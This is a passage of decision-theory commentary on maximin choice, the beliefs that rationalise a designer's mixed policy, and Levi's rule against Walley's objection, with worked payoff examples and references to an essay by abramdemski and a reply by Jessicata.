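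A maximin designer who can mix T and B chooses the fair coin. At p = 0.5 the coin ties with T and B for the highest expected payoff, so an observer could attribute that belief to the designer. Suppose T's payoff in R rises from 1 to 3. The best guarantee now comes from running T with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, which pays 0.75 in each state. This mixture maximises expected payoff only if p is 0.75. The belief that would explain the designer's choice has moved from 0.5 to 0.75, although the designer has learned nothing about L. A designer who believed that p was 0.5 would run T, which has an expected payoff of 1.5 against 0.5 for B.

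Jessicata, a reader of abramdemski's essay, makes the same point about groups. Weights on the members' utilities can rationalise any outcome that cannot be improved for everyone, but the group need not have used weights to reach it. Her example is Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Abramdemski largely accepts the criticism.

Deleting policies in a single problem is safe if the agent chooses as if it had some belief. Predicting what the agent will do in the next problem requires more. Under Levi's rule, an agent may choose M over T in one problem, as if p were at least 0.6, and M over B in another, as if p were at most 0.4, so no single belief explains both choices.

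If the agent expects to face either of these problems with equal probability, it plans to take M in both cases, which gives 0.4 in each state. Taking T in the first problem and B in the second would give an expected 0.5 in each state. The agent's plan is therefore strictly dominated, although each choice is permissible on its own.

Walley worried about a similar case, in which a cautious person is offered both of Levi's first two gambles and turns each down separately, although taking both would have won $10 for certain. Levi answers that someone who expects both offers should consider them together, and that someone who does not expect the second has nothing to worry about when deciding on the first. A designer who compares whole policies follows the first part of this advice, but only for the choices that the model includes.
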